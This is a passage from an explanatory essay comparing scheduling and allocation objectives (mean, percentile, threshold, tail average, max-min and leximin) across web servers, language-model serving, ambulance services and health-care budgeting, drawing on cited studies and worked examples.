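Computer workloads often satisfy that condition for nearly all jobs. Harchol-Balter and Scully mention a study of Google's Borg scheduler in which the largest 1% of jobs made up 99% of the total work. In a workload like that, only the very largest jobs are at risk, and the other 99% are safe at any load the server can sustain.

Harchol-Balter, Schroeder and colleagues tested this on a real web server in *Size-based Scheduling to Improve Web Performance*. They modified Linux to send small files first, using six priority classes to approximate SRPT (shortest remaining processing time), and replayed about a million requests from one busy hour of the 1998 football World Cup website. Compared with the usual equal sharing, the mean response time fell by a factor of 3 to 8 at the higher loads. Even at a load of 0.95, only 500 of the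 million requests finished later than they would have under equal sharing. In a variant where each visitor made several requests in a row, the largest file took 9.5 seconds instead of 8, but the largest 1% of requests as a group were slightly faster than under equal sharing.

This is good evidence about web servers, where a few huge files account for much of the traffic, but weaker evidence about services for people. A help desk where nearly every call lasts a few minutes, and an occasional caller needs an interpreter, has a workload more like the one in the table above than the World Cup website's. If such a desk is busy 90% of the time and can put calls on hold, SRPT will make that caller wait much longer than equal sharing would. Harchol-Balter and Scully attach a similar condition when they say that long jobs are not treated unfairly "provided that the utilization is not too high".

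An operator can also get much of the benefit without the risk. *PSBS* describes the Fair Sojourn Protocol (FSP), which simulates equal sharing in the background and records the order in which jobs would finish. The real server then works only on whichever unfinished job comes first in that order. In the three-job batch, FSP produces the same result as shortest first. When jobs keep arriving, a long job makes progress in the simulation even while it waits on the real server, so it eventually reaches the front. If the operator knows job lengths exactly, no job finishes later than it would have under equal sharing, at any load. The mean can be somewhat higher than under SRPT.

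Both rules depend on knowing how long a job will take. Overestimating a job's length mostly delays that job, but underestimating it can delay many others, because a long job wrongly estimated to be nearly finished can hold the server while short jobs wait. According to *PSBS*, these errors are especially damaging when a few jobs are far longer than the rest, which is also when SRPT is otherwise most attractive.

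### People who live far away

Minimising an average has a similar effect on where planners locate ambulances, where the people who take longest to serve are those who live far from everyone else. Shehadeh and Snyder (2021), in *Equity in Stochastic Healthcare Facility Location*, describe the two classical versions of the problem. In the *p-median* problem, the planner places p facilities to minimise the average distance between people and their nearest facility, weighted by the demand at each place. In the *p-center* problem, the planner minimises the longest distance instead, which is a max-min objective.

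Suppose a town has two districts 10 km apart, each with 45 patients, and a village with 10 patients lies 40 km beyond the nearer district. The planner can afford two ambulance bases and must put each in one of these three places.

| Location of the two bases | Average distance | Longest distance |
|---|---|---|
| One in each district | 4 km | 40 km |
| One in a district, one in the village | 4.5 km | 10 km |

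Minimising the average puts both bases in the town. A base in the second district saves 45 people 10 km each, or 450 km in total, while a base in the village saves 10 people 40 km each, or 400 km. The village goes without a base because it has few people, even though each of them would save four times as much. Putting the second base in the village would raise the average by only half a kilometre and cut the longest distance by three quarters. With other numbers, the increase in the average could be much larger. If the village had a single patient, a base there would save that person 40 km but add 450 km to the town's total.

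The effect on the village is more predictable than on long jobs in a queue. A long job may benefit when the server clears short jobs quickly, but shorter journeys in town don't bring an ambulance closer to the village. Distance can also turn rural calls into long jobs. An ambulance that drives 40 km each way is unavailable for much longer than one that answers a nearby call, so a dispatcher minimising the average response time would often have a reason to take nearby calls first. To protect the village, a planner could still minimise the average distance but require, for instance, that nobody live more than 25 km from a base.

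### Long answers from a language model

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, so how long a request takes depends heavily on the length of the answer, which the operator doesn't know in advance. Several recent schedulers approximate SRPT by predicting that length, or at least ranking requests by it, and serving those with short answers first. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Prediction* that answer lengths are hard to predict, and that a scheduler that minimises the average wait offers little control over the slowest requests even if its predictions are perfect. When they ran the same prompts 20 times each, the standard deviation of the answer length reached 47% of its mean for one combination of model and task.

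Their own scheduler, UniBoost, builds on a rule from queueing theory called γ-Boost. First come, first served is the starting point, but each request gets a head start, or boost, and the server takes requests in order of arrival time minus boost. For a job of length w, the boost is

b(w) = (1/γ) · log(1/(1 − e^(−γw))),

which is large for short jobs and small for long ones. The parameter γ controls how strongly the rule favours short jobs. If γ is 0.1 per minute, a 1-minute job gets a boost of about 23.5 minutes and a 10-minute job gets about 4.6. The short job can then overtake a long one that arrived up to 19 minutes earlier, but not one that has waited longer than that. Under SRPT, by contrast, there is no limit on how long the 10-minute job may have waited before a newcomer overtakes it.

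The length of an answer isn't known in advance, so UniBoost calculates the boost from the length of the prompt and the number of tokens produced so far. It adjusts γ continually, using the gap between the 95th and 99th percentiles of recent response times. It also limits how often it interrupts a request, because the data for a half-finished answer takes up a lot of the processor's memory, and moving it out and back wastes time.

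Li and colleagues tested several schedulers on a mixture of 70% reasoning tasks and 30% requests from Microsoft Azure's records. Their baseline was a version of SRPT that was given every answer's length in advance. The table shows how the time to complete an answer changed relative to that baseline.

| Scheduler | Mean | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin (turns for each request) | +12.3% | +13.2% | +7.6% |
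| Shortest job first | +11.1% | +12.5% | −11.2% |
| UniBoost | +19.1% | −1.1% | −35.1% |

SRPT had the lowest mean, as theory would suggest. For this workload, choosing UniBoost instead would raise the average by 19% and cut the 99th percentile by 35%. But SRPT beat round-robin, the method closest to equal sharing, on all three measures, so serving short requests first did not lengthen the tail compared with that method. UniBoost's higher mean may also matter less to people who read an answer as it appears, because the average wait for the first token fell by 52%. A program that needs the complete answer would not benefit from the earlier start.

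The comparison covers all requests together, so it doesn't show whether users with long answers gained. In a separate experiment by Li and colleagues, nine requests in ten were short (about 100 tokens of output) and one in ten was long (about 6,000), at a load of 0.99. Long requests took just over 88 seconds on average under all four schedulers, and those that arrived later did no worse than those that arrived earlier, so none of the schedulers caused starvation. SRPT did interrupt long requests for longer, with a 99th percentile time on hold of 18.6 seconds, against 9.1 for UniBoost and 6.6 for round-robin. The slowest long request took 246 seconds under both SRPT and UniBoost and 206 under round-robin, but the slowest request in a single experiment is weak evidence about the schedulers in general.

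This mixture was favourable to long requests. They made up about four fifths of the tokens the system had to process, so the short requests that could overtake them used only a small part of its capacity. The one-half condition for a single server applies only loosely to a language model server, which handles many requests at once. But the same reasoning suggests that a harder test for long requests would be a service that runs close to capacity on short questions and occasionally receives a very long task.

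## What do percentile and threshold targets reward, and whom do they leave out?

An average can hide very long waits, so managers of emergency services often set a time limit instead. Under an eight-minute target, a call that an ambulance reaches at 7:59 counts the same as one it reaches at 2:00, and a call that has already missed the limit can't lower the score any further. Suppose a dispatcher has one free ambulance and two callers, each six minutes' drive away, and one called ten minutes ago while the other has just called. Only the new caller can still count as a success, so the target favours sending the ambulance to them. If another call comes in before the ambulance is free again, the first caller is passed over again. Long jobs can also wait indefinitely when a server takes the shortest job first, but under the ambulance target a caller loses priority because they have already waited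 too long.

A percentile objective has no fixed limit, but the slowest tenth of callers can wait any length of time without changing the 90th percentile. MLCommons's two-second limit on the 99th percentile likewise allows one request in a hundred to wait indefinitely. The operator can also influence who ends up in the slowest tenth, and it usually saves the most resources by leaving the people who are hardest to serve there.

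The earlier example of two ambulance bases, with 45 patients in each of two town districts and 10 in a remote village, shows how minimising a percentile differs from minimising the average. With both bases in the town, 90 of the 100 patients have a base in their own district, so the 90th-percentile distance is zero. Moving one base to the village would raise it to 10 km, the distance between the districts, so a planner who minimises the 90th percentile would keep both bases in the town however far away the village was. A planner who minimises the average also leaves the village without a base, but would move one there if it were more than 45 km away. With a threshold, the choice depends on the limit. If the limit is 8 km, both bases stay in the town, where they cover 90 patients rather than 55, but if it is 10 km, one goes to the village because that brings everyone within range.

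### England's eight-minute target

Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, describe what happened when the four countries of the United Kingdom adopted the same target but enforced it differently. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of the most urgent calls, then called category A, within eight minutes. England and Wales set 2001 as the deadline, and Northern Ireland and Scotland set later ones. Only England made the target part of published "star ratings", which named the worst services and put their chief executives' jobs at risk. A service that reached fewer than 65% of category A calls in time got no stars.

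Three English services met the target in 2000–01, and 26 of 31 did in 2004–05. Wales and Scotland were still below 60% in 2005–06. The star ratings had no eight-minute target for less urgent calls, and England's performance on those hardly changed. This is good evidence that the target affected what English services did, at least when failure had consequences.

Some of the reported improvement was false. The Commission for Health Improvement, which inspected the services, counted how many calls had each recorded response time. If the times were recorded honestly, the counts should decline fairly smoothly after eight minutes. For services with a sharp drop there, the inspectors used the pattern between 7:01 and 8:00 to predict how many calls should fall between 8:01 and 9:00, and often found far fewer. Staff in about a third of services had "corrected" late times by hand. But the inspectors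 estimated that these corrections improved a service's result by at most 6%, while reported performance had risen by up to 20%, so much of the gain was real.

Each service decided which calls belonged in category A, and the proportion varied fivefold between services. Staff at many services alleged that controllers chose a call's category based on whether an ambulance could get there in time, though the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. Some services also allegedly concentrated ambulances in densely populated areas at the expense of rural patients. A second target, to reach 95% of category A calls within 14 minutes in urban areas or 19 minutes in rural ones, limited how many late calls a service could neglect.

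By 2015, the eight-minute limit covered nearly half of all emergency calls. NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme* (2017) lists the inefficient practices that followed. Services sent several vehicles to one call, and they sent cars "to stop the clock" even when the patient needed an ambulance to get to hospital. The further wait for that ambulance did not appear in the statistics. The National Audit Office's *NHS Ambulance Services* (2017) reports that services sent out and then stood down about 3.7 million vehicles in 2015–16. Most patients in the larger of the two urgent groups gained no clinical benefit from a response within eight minutes. The remaining callers had no national time standard, and some waited for hours.

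A threshold doesn't explain all of this. Sending a car to stop the clock would also improve an average if the service measured the time to the first arrival, so the fault there was in what counted as a response. The threshold more directly explains why calls that were already late got little attention. A service that is quicker for most people can still be slower for the last few. In the National Audit Office's figures for urgent calls, the North West service reached half of its patients within 6 minutes 42 seconds, compared with 10 minutes 38 seconds in the East Midlands. But the North West took almost 41 minutes to reach 99% of its patients, and the East Midlands took less than 35.

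### What changed in 2017

NHS England gave call handlers more time to find out what was wrong before sending a vehicle, sorted calls into four new categories, and replaced the eight-minute target with mean and 90th-percentile standards. Turner, Jacques and colleagues (2017), a team at the University of Sheffield, evaluated the first two changes in *Ambulance Response Programme*.

The first trial began in four services in October 2015. For all but the most critical calls, it extended the latest time the response clock could start from 60 to 180 seconds after the service answered. The researchers compared these services with four others that kept the old rule, using weekly data from October 2014 to spring 2016 and adjusting for season, call volume and the hours ambulances lost queuing at hospitals. "Red 2" calls were serious ones such as strokes, and "Green 2" calls were less urgent but still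 needed a vehicle.

| Measure | Change relative to the comparison services |
|---|---|
| Red 2 calls reached within 8 minutes of clock start | Up 6.6 percentage points |
| Red 2, median time from call to arrival | No significant change |
| Red 2, 95th percentile from call to arrival | Down 167 seconds at once, then 8 seconds a week |
| Green 2, median time from call to arrival | Up 149 seconds |
| Green 2, 95th percentile from call to arrival | No significant change |

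When the researchers included London and the South West, which had started earlier, the first figure was 5.8 points. This figure is a poor guide to what patients experienced, because the clock could now start later, so a wait of the same length from the original call could count as a success. Turner and colleagues consider the gain real, since call handlers also held vehicles back while they asked more questions. But the median Red 2 patient still waited as long after calling as before the change. The fall in the 95th percentile is better evidence, because that measure starts when the call connects. The services also assigned fewer vehicles per call, which the researchers estimated would free a vehicle more than 10,000 times a week across England. The change also lengthened typical waits for less urgent patients.

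Both groups of services were still working to the eight-minute target, so this trial shows the effect of relaxing one of the target's rules and doesn't compare a threshold with a mean or a percentile. The trial of the new call categories, in three services, had no comparison group, and the researchers concluded that they could not call the new system "better" or "worse". NHS South, Central and West's *Ambulance Response Programme (ARP) Impact Assessment* adds that the results for patients' health were inconclusive and that the evaluation did not follow patients through hospital care.

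Rural patients may have benefited. NHS England reports that in the West Midlands, the time needed to reach 95% of patients had been 5.5 minutes longer in rural areas than in urban ones, and under the new categories it was 7.5 minutes shorter. The Sheffield team found that the longest rural response times were shorter in two of the three services, but that urban areas were under clear pressure.

NHS England chose the 90th percentile because the public understands "9 out of 10", and because the old 75% standard let services miss the limit for a quarter of patients. It added a mean standard for the most urgent calls so that every patient would count. In most categories, if a patient needs to go to hospital, the clock now stops only when a vehicle that can take them arrives. Hunt (2017), then Health Secretary, told Parliament that the mean and the 90th percentile would improve the management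 of "tail" waits. The mean suits that purpose better, because delays beyond the 90th percentile still raise it.

The table compares the standards with performance in May 2025, as given in the Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times* (2025).

| Category | Mean standard | Mean, May 2025 | 90th-percentile standard | 90th percentile, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, life-threatening | 7 min | 7 min 51 s | 15 min | Within the standard |
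| 2, emergency | 18 min | 27 min 54 s | 40 min | 57 min |
| 3, urgent | None | 1 h 35 min | 2 h | 3 h 37 min |
| 4, less urgent | None | 2 h 7 min | 3 h | 4 h 50 min |

The Nuffield Trust estimates that services would have met the old Category 1 target of 75% within eight minutes that month, even though they missed the new mean standard. In the July 2026 figures from NHS England's *Statistical Note*, given earlier, services also missed the mean standard but met the percentile standard. The new standards have made long waits for less urgent calls visible but haven't ended them. In December 2022, the worst month, one in ten Category 3 patients waited more than 11 hours, and the 90th percentile doesn't show how much longer they waited.

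### Counting survivors

Both the old and the new standards measure how quickly help arrives. As Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* points out, staff could turn up, do little and still meet them. Erkut, Ingolfsson and Erdoğan (2007), in *Ambulance Location for Maximum Survival*, propose that planners instead maximise the expected number of survivors. This requires a survival curve, which gives a patient's chance of survival for each response time. One of the curves they discuss comes from cardiac arrests in Ontario. If an ambulance takes t minutes, the chance of surviving until discharge from hospital is

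s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(0.679 + 0.262t)).

The estimated chance of survival is about 23% for a response in 2 minutes, 5.9% for 8 minutes, 4.6% for 9 and 0.3% for 20. An eight-minute target counts responses in 2 and 8 minutes as equally good, though the patient is about four times as likely to survive with the 2-minute response. It also counts 8 minutes as a success and 9 as a failure, though the chance of survival differs by only 1.3 percentage points.

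The choice of objective can change where an ambulance should be based. Erkut and colleagues imagine two towns 18 minutes apart, one with ten calls and the other with one. With a nine-minute limit, the best site is halfway between them, since an ambulance there covers all eleven calls. On the Ontario curve, about 0.5 patients would be expected to survive. Basing the ambulance in the larger town would raise that to about 3.4, but it would lower the chance of survival for the patient in the smaller town from 4.6% to 0.5%.

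They then tested the idea on data from Edmonton in Canada, with 180 places where calls arose and 16 possible station sites. For each number of stations from 1 to 16, they found the best sites under three objectives and compared the expected survivors. The sites that maximised coverage gave up to 7.7% fewer survivors than the best possible, and those that minimised average distance gave up to 23.5% fewer. When the number of stations rose from eight to nine, the coverage model's new arrangement reduced expected survivors. The model could increase coverage by bringing distant areas just inside the limit, even though few patients there would survive and responses elsewhere would be slower. With 13 stations it covered the whole city, so adding more could not improve coverage.

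Those figures assume that every journey takes a predictable time. When response times were allowed to vary, the coverage model's average shortfall was only about 0.9%, and in half of the 16 cases there was none. With varying times, the chance of an ambulance arriving within the limit falls gradually with distance, much as the chance of survival does. When the model also allowed for busy ambulances, the two objectives performed about equally well. A planner who models uncertainty realistically can therefore choose good sites with a threshold. But a dispatcher who can see that a call has already waited nine minutes has no such uncertainty, so the threshold still gives them an incentive to neglect late calls.

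Maximising survivors is a mean objective in which each person's utility is their chance of survival. It can disadvantage remote patients even more than minimising average distance does. On the Ontario curve, cutting a response from 4 minutes to 2 adds eight percentage points to a patient's chance of survival, while cutting one from 30 minutes to 20 adds less than a third of a point. That is a reason to concentrate on nearby patients if the aim is to save as many people as possible from cardiac arrest, but a poor reason to leave someone with a broken hip on the floor, since they suffer for as long as they wait. Erkut and colleagues acknowledge that they had survival curves only for cardiac arrest. Some of their experiments apply the cardiac arrest curve to all urgent calls, so their comparisons between objectives are more reliable than their estimates of how many people survive.

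### Averaging the tail

A planner without a survival curve can still take account of how long the late calls wait by using the tail average. If the waits of n users run from shortest to longest, w₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ w₍ₙ₎, and the chosen worst-off fraction contains k people, the tail average is

(w₍ₙ₋ₖ₊₁₎ + … + w₍ₙ₎)/k.

Suppose ten callers wait 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 14 and 30 minutes. The worst 20% of waits are the last two, so the tail average is (14 + 30)/2 = 22 minutes. The table shows how this and other measures change if the tenth caller waits 90 minutes instead, or if the dispatcher reaches the ninth caller in 9 minutes by making the tenth wait 60.

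| Measure | Original waits | Last caller waits 90 | Ninth waits 9, last waits 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share reached within 8 minutes | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 90th percentile | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Mean | 8.2 | 14.2 | 10.7 |
| Average of the worst 20% | 22 | 52 | 34.5 |

The extra hour for the last caller has no effect on the first two measures. In the final column, the 90th percentile improves because the dispatcher saves one person five minutes by making another wait half an hour longer. The mean and the tail average both get worse, but the tail average worsens more because it divides the delay between two people instead of ten.

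The tail average equals the mean if the chosen fraction is everybody, and the longest wait if it is a single person. The average of the worst 10% is never lower than the 90th percentile, so a service that keeps that average under 15 minutes keeps the 90th percentile under 15 too. But the tail average leaves out everyone outside the chosen fraction. In the original list, the first eight callers could all wait 14 minutes without changing the tail average, though the mean would almost double, to 15.6. An operator who adopts the tail average would therefore want to limit the mean as well.

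The tail average also has a mathematical advantage. One can calculate it without first deciding who the worst-off people are, by choosing the number t that minimises

t + (1/k) × the sum of every wait's excess over t.

In the example, any t from 8 to 14 minimizes the total. With t = 8, the last two callers wait 6 and 22 minutes longer than that, so the total is 8 + (6 + 22)/2 = 22 minutes. Raising t by a minute adds one minute to the first term and removes 1/k of a minute for each person who waits longer than t. The total therefore falls while more than k people wait longer than t, and rises once fewer than k do. The minimum is the average of the k longest waits.

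This lets a planner minimise the tail average with standard methods. If every wait is a linear function of the decisions, such as how many hours of staff time to assign to each district, the problem is a linear program, which computers can solve at a very large scale. A percentile is much harder to minimise. Suppose there are ten callers. Plan P makes Ann wait 20 minutes, plan Q makes Bob wait 20, and under each plan the other nine callers don't wait. Both plans have a 90th percentile of zero. A plan halfway between them, in which Ann and Bob each wait 10 minutes, has a 90th percentile of 10. A search that moves from P towards Q in small steps therefore finds only worse plans on the way, and an exact method generally needs a yes-or-no variable for each caller to decide who is left out. The average of the worst 20% is 10 minutes under all three plans.

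The advantage is smaller for problems that already involve yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to open a station at a site. Erkut and colleagues note that standard software can typically solve ordinary coverage problems easily, and their Edmonton versions took at most a second.

### What percentiles do well

Percentiles and thresholds are popular for good reason. Anyone can understand a target of helping nine out of ten patients within 15 minutes, and an auditor can check it by counting. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that published measures improve services when the public can easily see who is performing badly. If they are right, a simple target that changes behaviour may do more good than a better measure that people ignore.

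A percentile is also robust to outliers. Suppose that, among 1,000 calls, a crew forgets to record its arrival and a 10-minute response appears as 600 minutes. That error adds about 35 seconds to the mean and, if the 90th percentile is around 15 minutes, nearly six minutes to the average of the slowest 10%, but it barely changes the 90th percentile. A manager can also calculate the 90th percentile while the slowest few callers are still waiting, which is impossible for the mean or the average of the slowest 10%.

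Thresholds can also make cheating easier to detect. The inspectors in England knew to look at the eight-minute mark, because altering a record by a few seconds could change the result only there. Under a mean standard, staff could take a minute off any call and improve the score slightly without leaving a suspicious spike.

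## When does putting the worst-off first help, and when does it waste capacity?

A max-min objective counts only the worst-off user, whom a percentile target is most likely to leave out, so an operator can't improve the score by neglecting someone. How much other users lose depends mostly on how much capacity the worst-off user needs for each unit of benefit.

### Raising everyone together

Network engineers often divide capacity by max-min fairness, and they have a standard way of computing it, known as progressive filling or water-filling. *Max-Min Fair Resource Allocation in Millimetre-Wave Backhauls* (2017) sets it out for a wireless network:

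1. Start everybody at zero.
2. Raise all the allocations together, at the same speed.
3. When somebody has all they asked for, or a resource they depend on runs out, freeze their allocation.
4. Keep raising the others until nobody is left to raise.

Suppose there are 12 units of capacity. Ann wants 1 unit, Bob 3, Cara 6 and Dev 10.

| Stage | Ann | Bob | Cara | Dev | Units left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
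| Ann has enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Bob has enough | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Capacity runs out | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Plain max-min doesn't require the last two stages. Ann wants only 1 unit, so the smallest allocation can't exceed 1, and a plan that gives everyone 1 unit and leaves 8 units idle gets the same score as the plan in the last row. Leximin rejects the idle plan because the second-smallest allocation could be 3 instead of 1. Engineers who call an allocation "max-min fair" usually mean the leximin version. Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Max-Min Fair Resource Allocations Quickly on Large Graphs*, define a max-min fair allocation as one where nobody can get more without reducing the share of someone who has the same amount or less.

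The procedure also works when users share several resources, such as the links of a network. *Fair sharing of resources in a supply network with constraints* (2011) compares it to cutting a series of cakes. The tightest link fills up first, and everyone whose route crosses it gets an equal share. The other users' shares keep growing until the next link is full. An allocation is max-min fair if and only if every flow has a bottleneck, meaning a full link on which no other flow gets more. *Max-min Fairness in 802.11 Mesh Networks* (2010) extends this simple check from wired to wireless networks.

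Simple filling fails when a request can split across several routes, because a fair share on each link no longer guarantees a fair share overall. The operator must then solve a series of optimisation problems, one for the smallest allocation, one for the second smallest, and so on. In principle, a single weighted sum could replace the series, with weights of 1, ε, ε² and so on, starting from the smallest allocation, for some small ε. But with many requests, the last weights become too small for a computer to handle accurately.

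Slow calculation can waste capacity, so the worst-off may do better under an approximate allocation than under an exact one that arrives late. Microsoft's Azure network recalculates its allocations every five minutes, and Namyar and colleagues found that existing methods often took two or three times that long. In a test on five hours of Azure traffic, a method that took ten minutes lost 10–30% in efficiency and 20–60% in fairness compared with one that finished on time, because it divided capacity according to outdated demands. Their method guarantees each request an allocation within a chosen factor of the exact one. In production it ran 2.4 times as fast as its predecessor on average, with no loss of fairness or efficiency.

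### When the total can't fall

Leximin works best in cases like selecting members of citizens' assemblies. Organisers invite thousands of randomly chosen people and draw a panel from those who volunteer. Some groups, such as graduates, volunteer more often than others, so organisers set quotas to make the panel resemble the population. To meet these quotas, people from groups underrepresented among the volunteers need a higher chance of selection, so it is usually impossible to give every volunteer an equal chance.

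*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) compares an older selection method with one that applies leximin to the volunteers' chances. The older method picked people one at a time while trying not to break a quota. The new one computes the best lottery over complete panels by the leximin standard. In one assembly, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4%. The unluckiest volunteer had a chance of at most 0.03% under the older method and 2.6% under leximin. Across ten assemblies, the lowest chance under leximin was between 26% and 65% of the average chance. In the median assembly, the older method gave 46% of volunteers a lower chance than anyone had under leximin, so the change helped more than a handful of people.

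Volunteers' chances of getting a seat add up to the number of seats, so raising the lowest chances can't reduce the total. It only shifts chances between volunteers, and a percentage point is worth the same to each of them. Few services work this way. Bertsimas and colleagues, reviewing earlier work in *The Price of Fairness*, mention a facility-location problem where fairness doesn't reduce efficiency and wireless networks where max-min is severely inefficient. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) cites a more hopeful result for indivisible items whose value to each user is random. Under fairly restrictive assumptions, a max-min fair allocation comes close to the highest possible total as the problem grows. But when values are random, a user who gets little from one item may get a lot from another, whereas max-min can waste capacity on a user who gets little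 from every item.

### One user who is hard to serve

Suppose an operator has 100 units of capacity for ten users. Nine of them get 1 unit of benefit from each unit of capacity, and the tenth gets 0.1. The operator maximizes total benefit, at 100, by giving the tenth user nothing.

Max-min makes everyone's benefit equal. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, give the formula. If user i gets aᵢ units of benefit from each unit of capacity, and there are B units to share, everyone ends up with

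u₀ = B / (1/a₁ + … + 1/aₙ).

Here that is 100/(9 + 10), or about 5.26 each, for a total of 52.6. The tenth user takes more than half of the capacity. The table shows how the result changes with the tenth user's rate.

| Benefit per unit for the tenth user | Benefit for each user | Total benefit | Capacity the tenth user takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 52.6 | 53% |
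| 0.01 | 0.9 | 9.2 | 92% |

If the tenth user is half as easy to serve as the others, max-min reduces the group's total benefit by 9%, which many people would accept. If that user is a hundredth as easy to serve, the loss is 91%, and even they get less than one unit of benefit. Leximin gives the same result as max-min here, because everybody is at the same level and nobody can rise without pushing someone else below it.

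An operator might limit the tenth user to 20 units of capacity, which at a rate of 0.1 gives them a benefit of 2. The lowest benefit then can't rise above 2, so plain max-min is satisfied once everyone has 2, which takes 38 units and leaves 62 idle. Under leximin, the other nine users share the remaining 80 units and get about 8.9 each, for a total benefit of 82. Combining the cap with leximin therefore recovers most of the lost benefit. But whoever sets the cap also settles most of the moral question of how much capacity the tenth user can claim.

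### Equal shares of what?

The other common remedy is to measure each user's benefit as a share of the most that user could get, as the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining rule does. With all the capacity, any one of the nine would get 100, and the tenth user would get 10. Equalizing the shares gives each user 10% of their maximum, so each of the nine gets 10 and the tenth gets 1, for a total of 91. The total never falls below 90, however hard the tenth user is to serve.

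In this example, giving each user the same share of their maximum benefit means giving everyone 10 units of capacity. *Routing Games with Progressive Filling* (2013) proves that progressive filling can equalise either the capacity people receive or the benefit they get from it, depending on how fast it raises each allocation. To keep benefits equal here, it has to raise the tenth user's capacity ten times as fast as anyone else's. An instruction to "raise everyone together" therefore has to specify whether capacity or benefit should rise equally. The total benefit is 91 with equal capacity and 52.6 with equal benefit.

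The right scale depends on why the tenth user's maximum is low. If they have a small job to run, it seems reasonable to judge them by how much of it gets done. If they are seriously ill, dividing by their maximum can count them as equally treated even though the illness leaves them worse off than others. Chen and Hooker object in their survey that the rule could give resources to people with colds to bring them to the same fraction of their potential health as patients with chronic kidney failure.

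Rescaling doesn't always protect the total either. Suppose the tenth user's job needs all 100 units before it produces anything. Giving that user any positive share of their maximum would leave the others with nothing, so everyone can get an equal share only if everyone gets zero. Chen and Hooker point out this flaw in the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Applying leximin to the shares avoids it by giving the tenth user nothing and dividing the capacity among the other nine.

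### A limit on the sacrifice

A rescaled benefit hides the conflict between the tenth user and the rest. Hooker and Williams (2011), in *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model*, keep benefits in their original units and limit how far the operator should go. Their rule builds on a suggestion by Alan Williams and Richard Cookson, and for two people it maximises

W(u₁, u₂) = 2 × min(u₁, u₂) + Δ, if the gap between u₁ and u₂ is at most Δ;

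W(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + u₂, if the gap is larger.

The first line is max-min and the second is total benefit. The 2 and the added Δ make the two lines equal when the gap is exactly Δ, so the score never jumps.

Suppose Ann gets 1 unit of benefit from each unit of capacity, Bob gets 0.1, and there are 11 units of capacity to share. They can get equal benefits of 1 each, or the highest total benefit, with 11 for Ann and nothing for Bob. The equal-benefit split scores 2 + Δ, and the unequal one scores 11 as long as Δ is below 11. The rule therefore chooses equal benefits only if Δ is more than 9, which is the total benefit lost by choosing them. In this case, Δ limits how much total benefit can be given up to help Bob.

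Hooker and Williams think Δ is easier to choose than the usual alternative, a weight on the worst-off person's utility, because Δ is in the same units as utility, which in health care might be years of life. They suggest working out the allocations for several values of Δ in typical cases, asking the people affected which they prefer, and then applying the chosen value consistently. Being able to choose Δ this way seems useful, though people who agree on a value in typical cases may still object when an unusual case arises.

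The rule can also be harsh, because Bob goes from an equal benefit to none as Δ falls from just above 9 to just below it. The drop is smaller when each extra unit of capacity does less good than the last. In Hooker and Williams's illustration, the last improvements in a sick person's health are very expensive, so under the rule the person misses out on those but still gets most of the earlier ones.

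Williams and Cookson also proposed the reverse rule, which starts with total benefit and switches to max-min when the gap exceeds Δ. With Δ at 5.5, it gives Ann 6 and Bob 0.5, a gap of exactly 5.5, while the first rule would give Bob nothing. A small Δ makes the first rule nearly utilitarian and the second nearly egalitarian, so an operator has to choose which rule to use as well as the value of Δ. *Operational Research* lists both among the methods for balancing efficiency and fairness, and notes that the second leads to a linear program, while the first needs yes-or-no variables.

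For n people, Hooker and Williams maximise

W = (n − 1)Δ + the sum over everyone of max(uᵢ − Δ, u_min),

where u_min is the lowest utility. Anyone within Δ of the worst-off person counts as if they were equally badly off. This brings back the weakness of plain max-min. With three people and Δ = 3, utilities of 0, 3 and 3 score 6, and so do 0, 0 and 0. The function can even penalise helping a worse-off person. Utilities of 0, 2 and 5 score 8, but moving one unit from the third person to the second gives 0, 3 and 4, which score only 7.

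Chen and Hooker handle these examples by applying a series of functions. They use the first, given above, only to set the lowest utility. The second gives extra weight to the second-worst-off person, and so on, until the next person is more than Δ above the worst-off. They then choose the remaining utilities to maximize total benefit.

They tested this on a health-care problem with 33 groups of patients and a fixed budget, where each group either gets a treatment or doesn't. They measured utility in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year of poor health as less than one year. The table shows some of the results without a tie-breaking rule.

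| Δ, in QALYs | Dialysis groups treated (of 12) | Heart bypass groups treated (of 9) | Pacemaker groups treated (of 3) | Average QALYs per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 7.54 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 7.23 |
| 4 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 7.09 |
| Above 13 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 5.94 |

Dialysis is expensive for the time it adds, so a planner maximising the total will fund bypass surgery instead. But dialysis patients are the worst off without treatment, and most of them get it once Δ reaches 1, which lowers the average by about 4%. The full leximin solution lowers it by 21%. Part of that loss comes from withdrawing pacemakers, which are relatively cheap, because the patients who need them would be better off without treatment than the other patients would. In this problem, giving the worst-off moderate priority is a much better trade-off than giving them absolute priority. Under the original Hooker–Williams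 rule, most dialysis groups got treatment only when Δ was above 5, and the less seriously ill groups got it first.

The average doesn't fall steadily as Δ rises, so a planner should try several values before choosing one. Chen and Hooker also warn that the costs and medical data are out of date, and that nobody should read the results as treatment advice.

### Which group is really the worst off?

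All these rules assume that the operator knows how well everyone is doing. A dispatcher can measure waits quite accurately, but the developer of an AI system often has to estimate each user group's satisfaction from a limited number of ratings. The lowest of many estimates is then likely to be too low.

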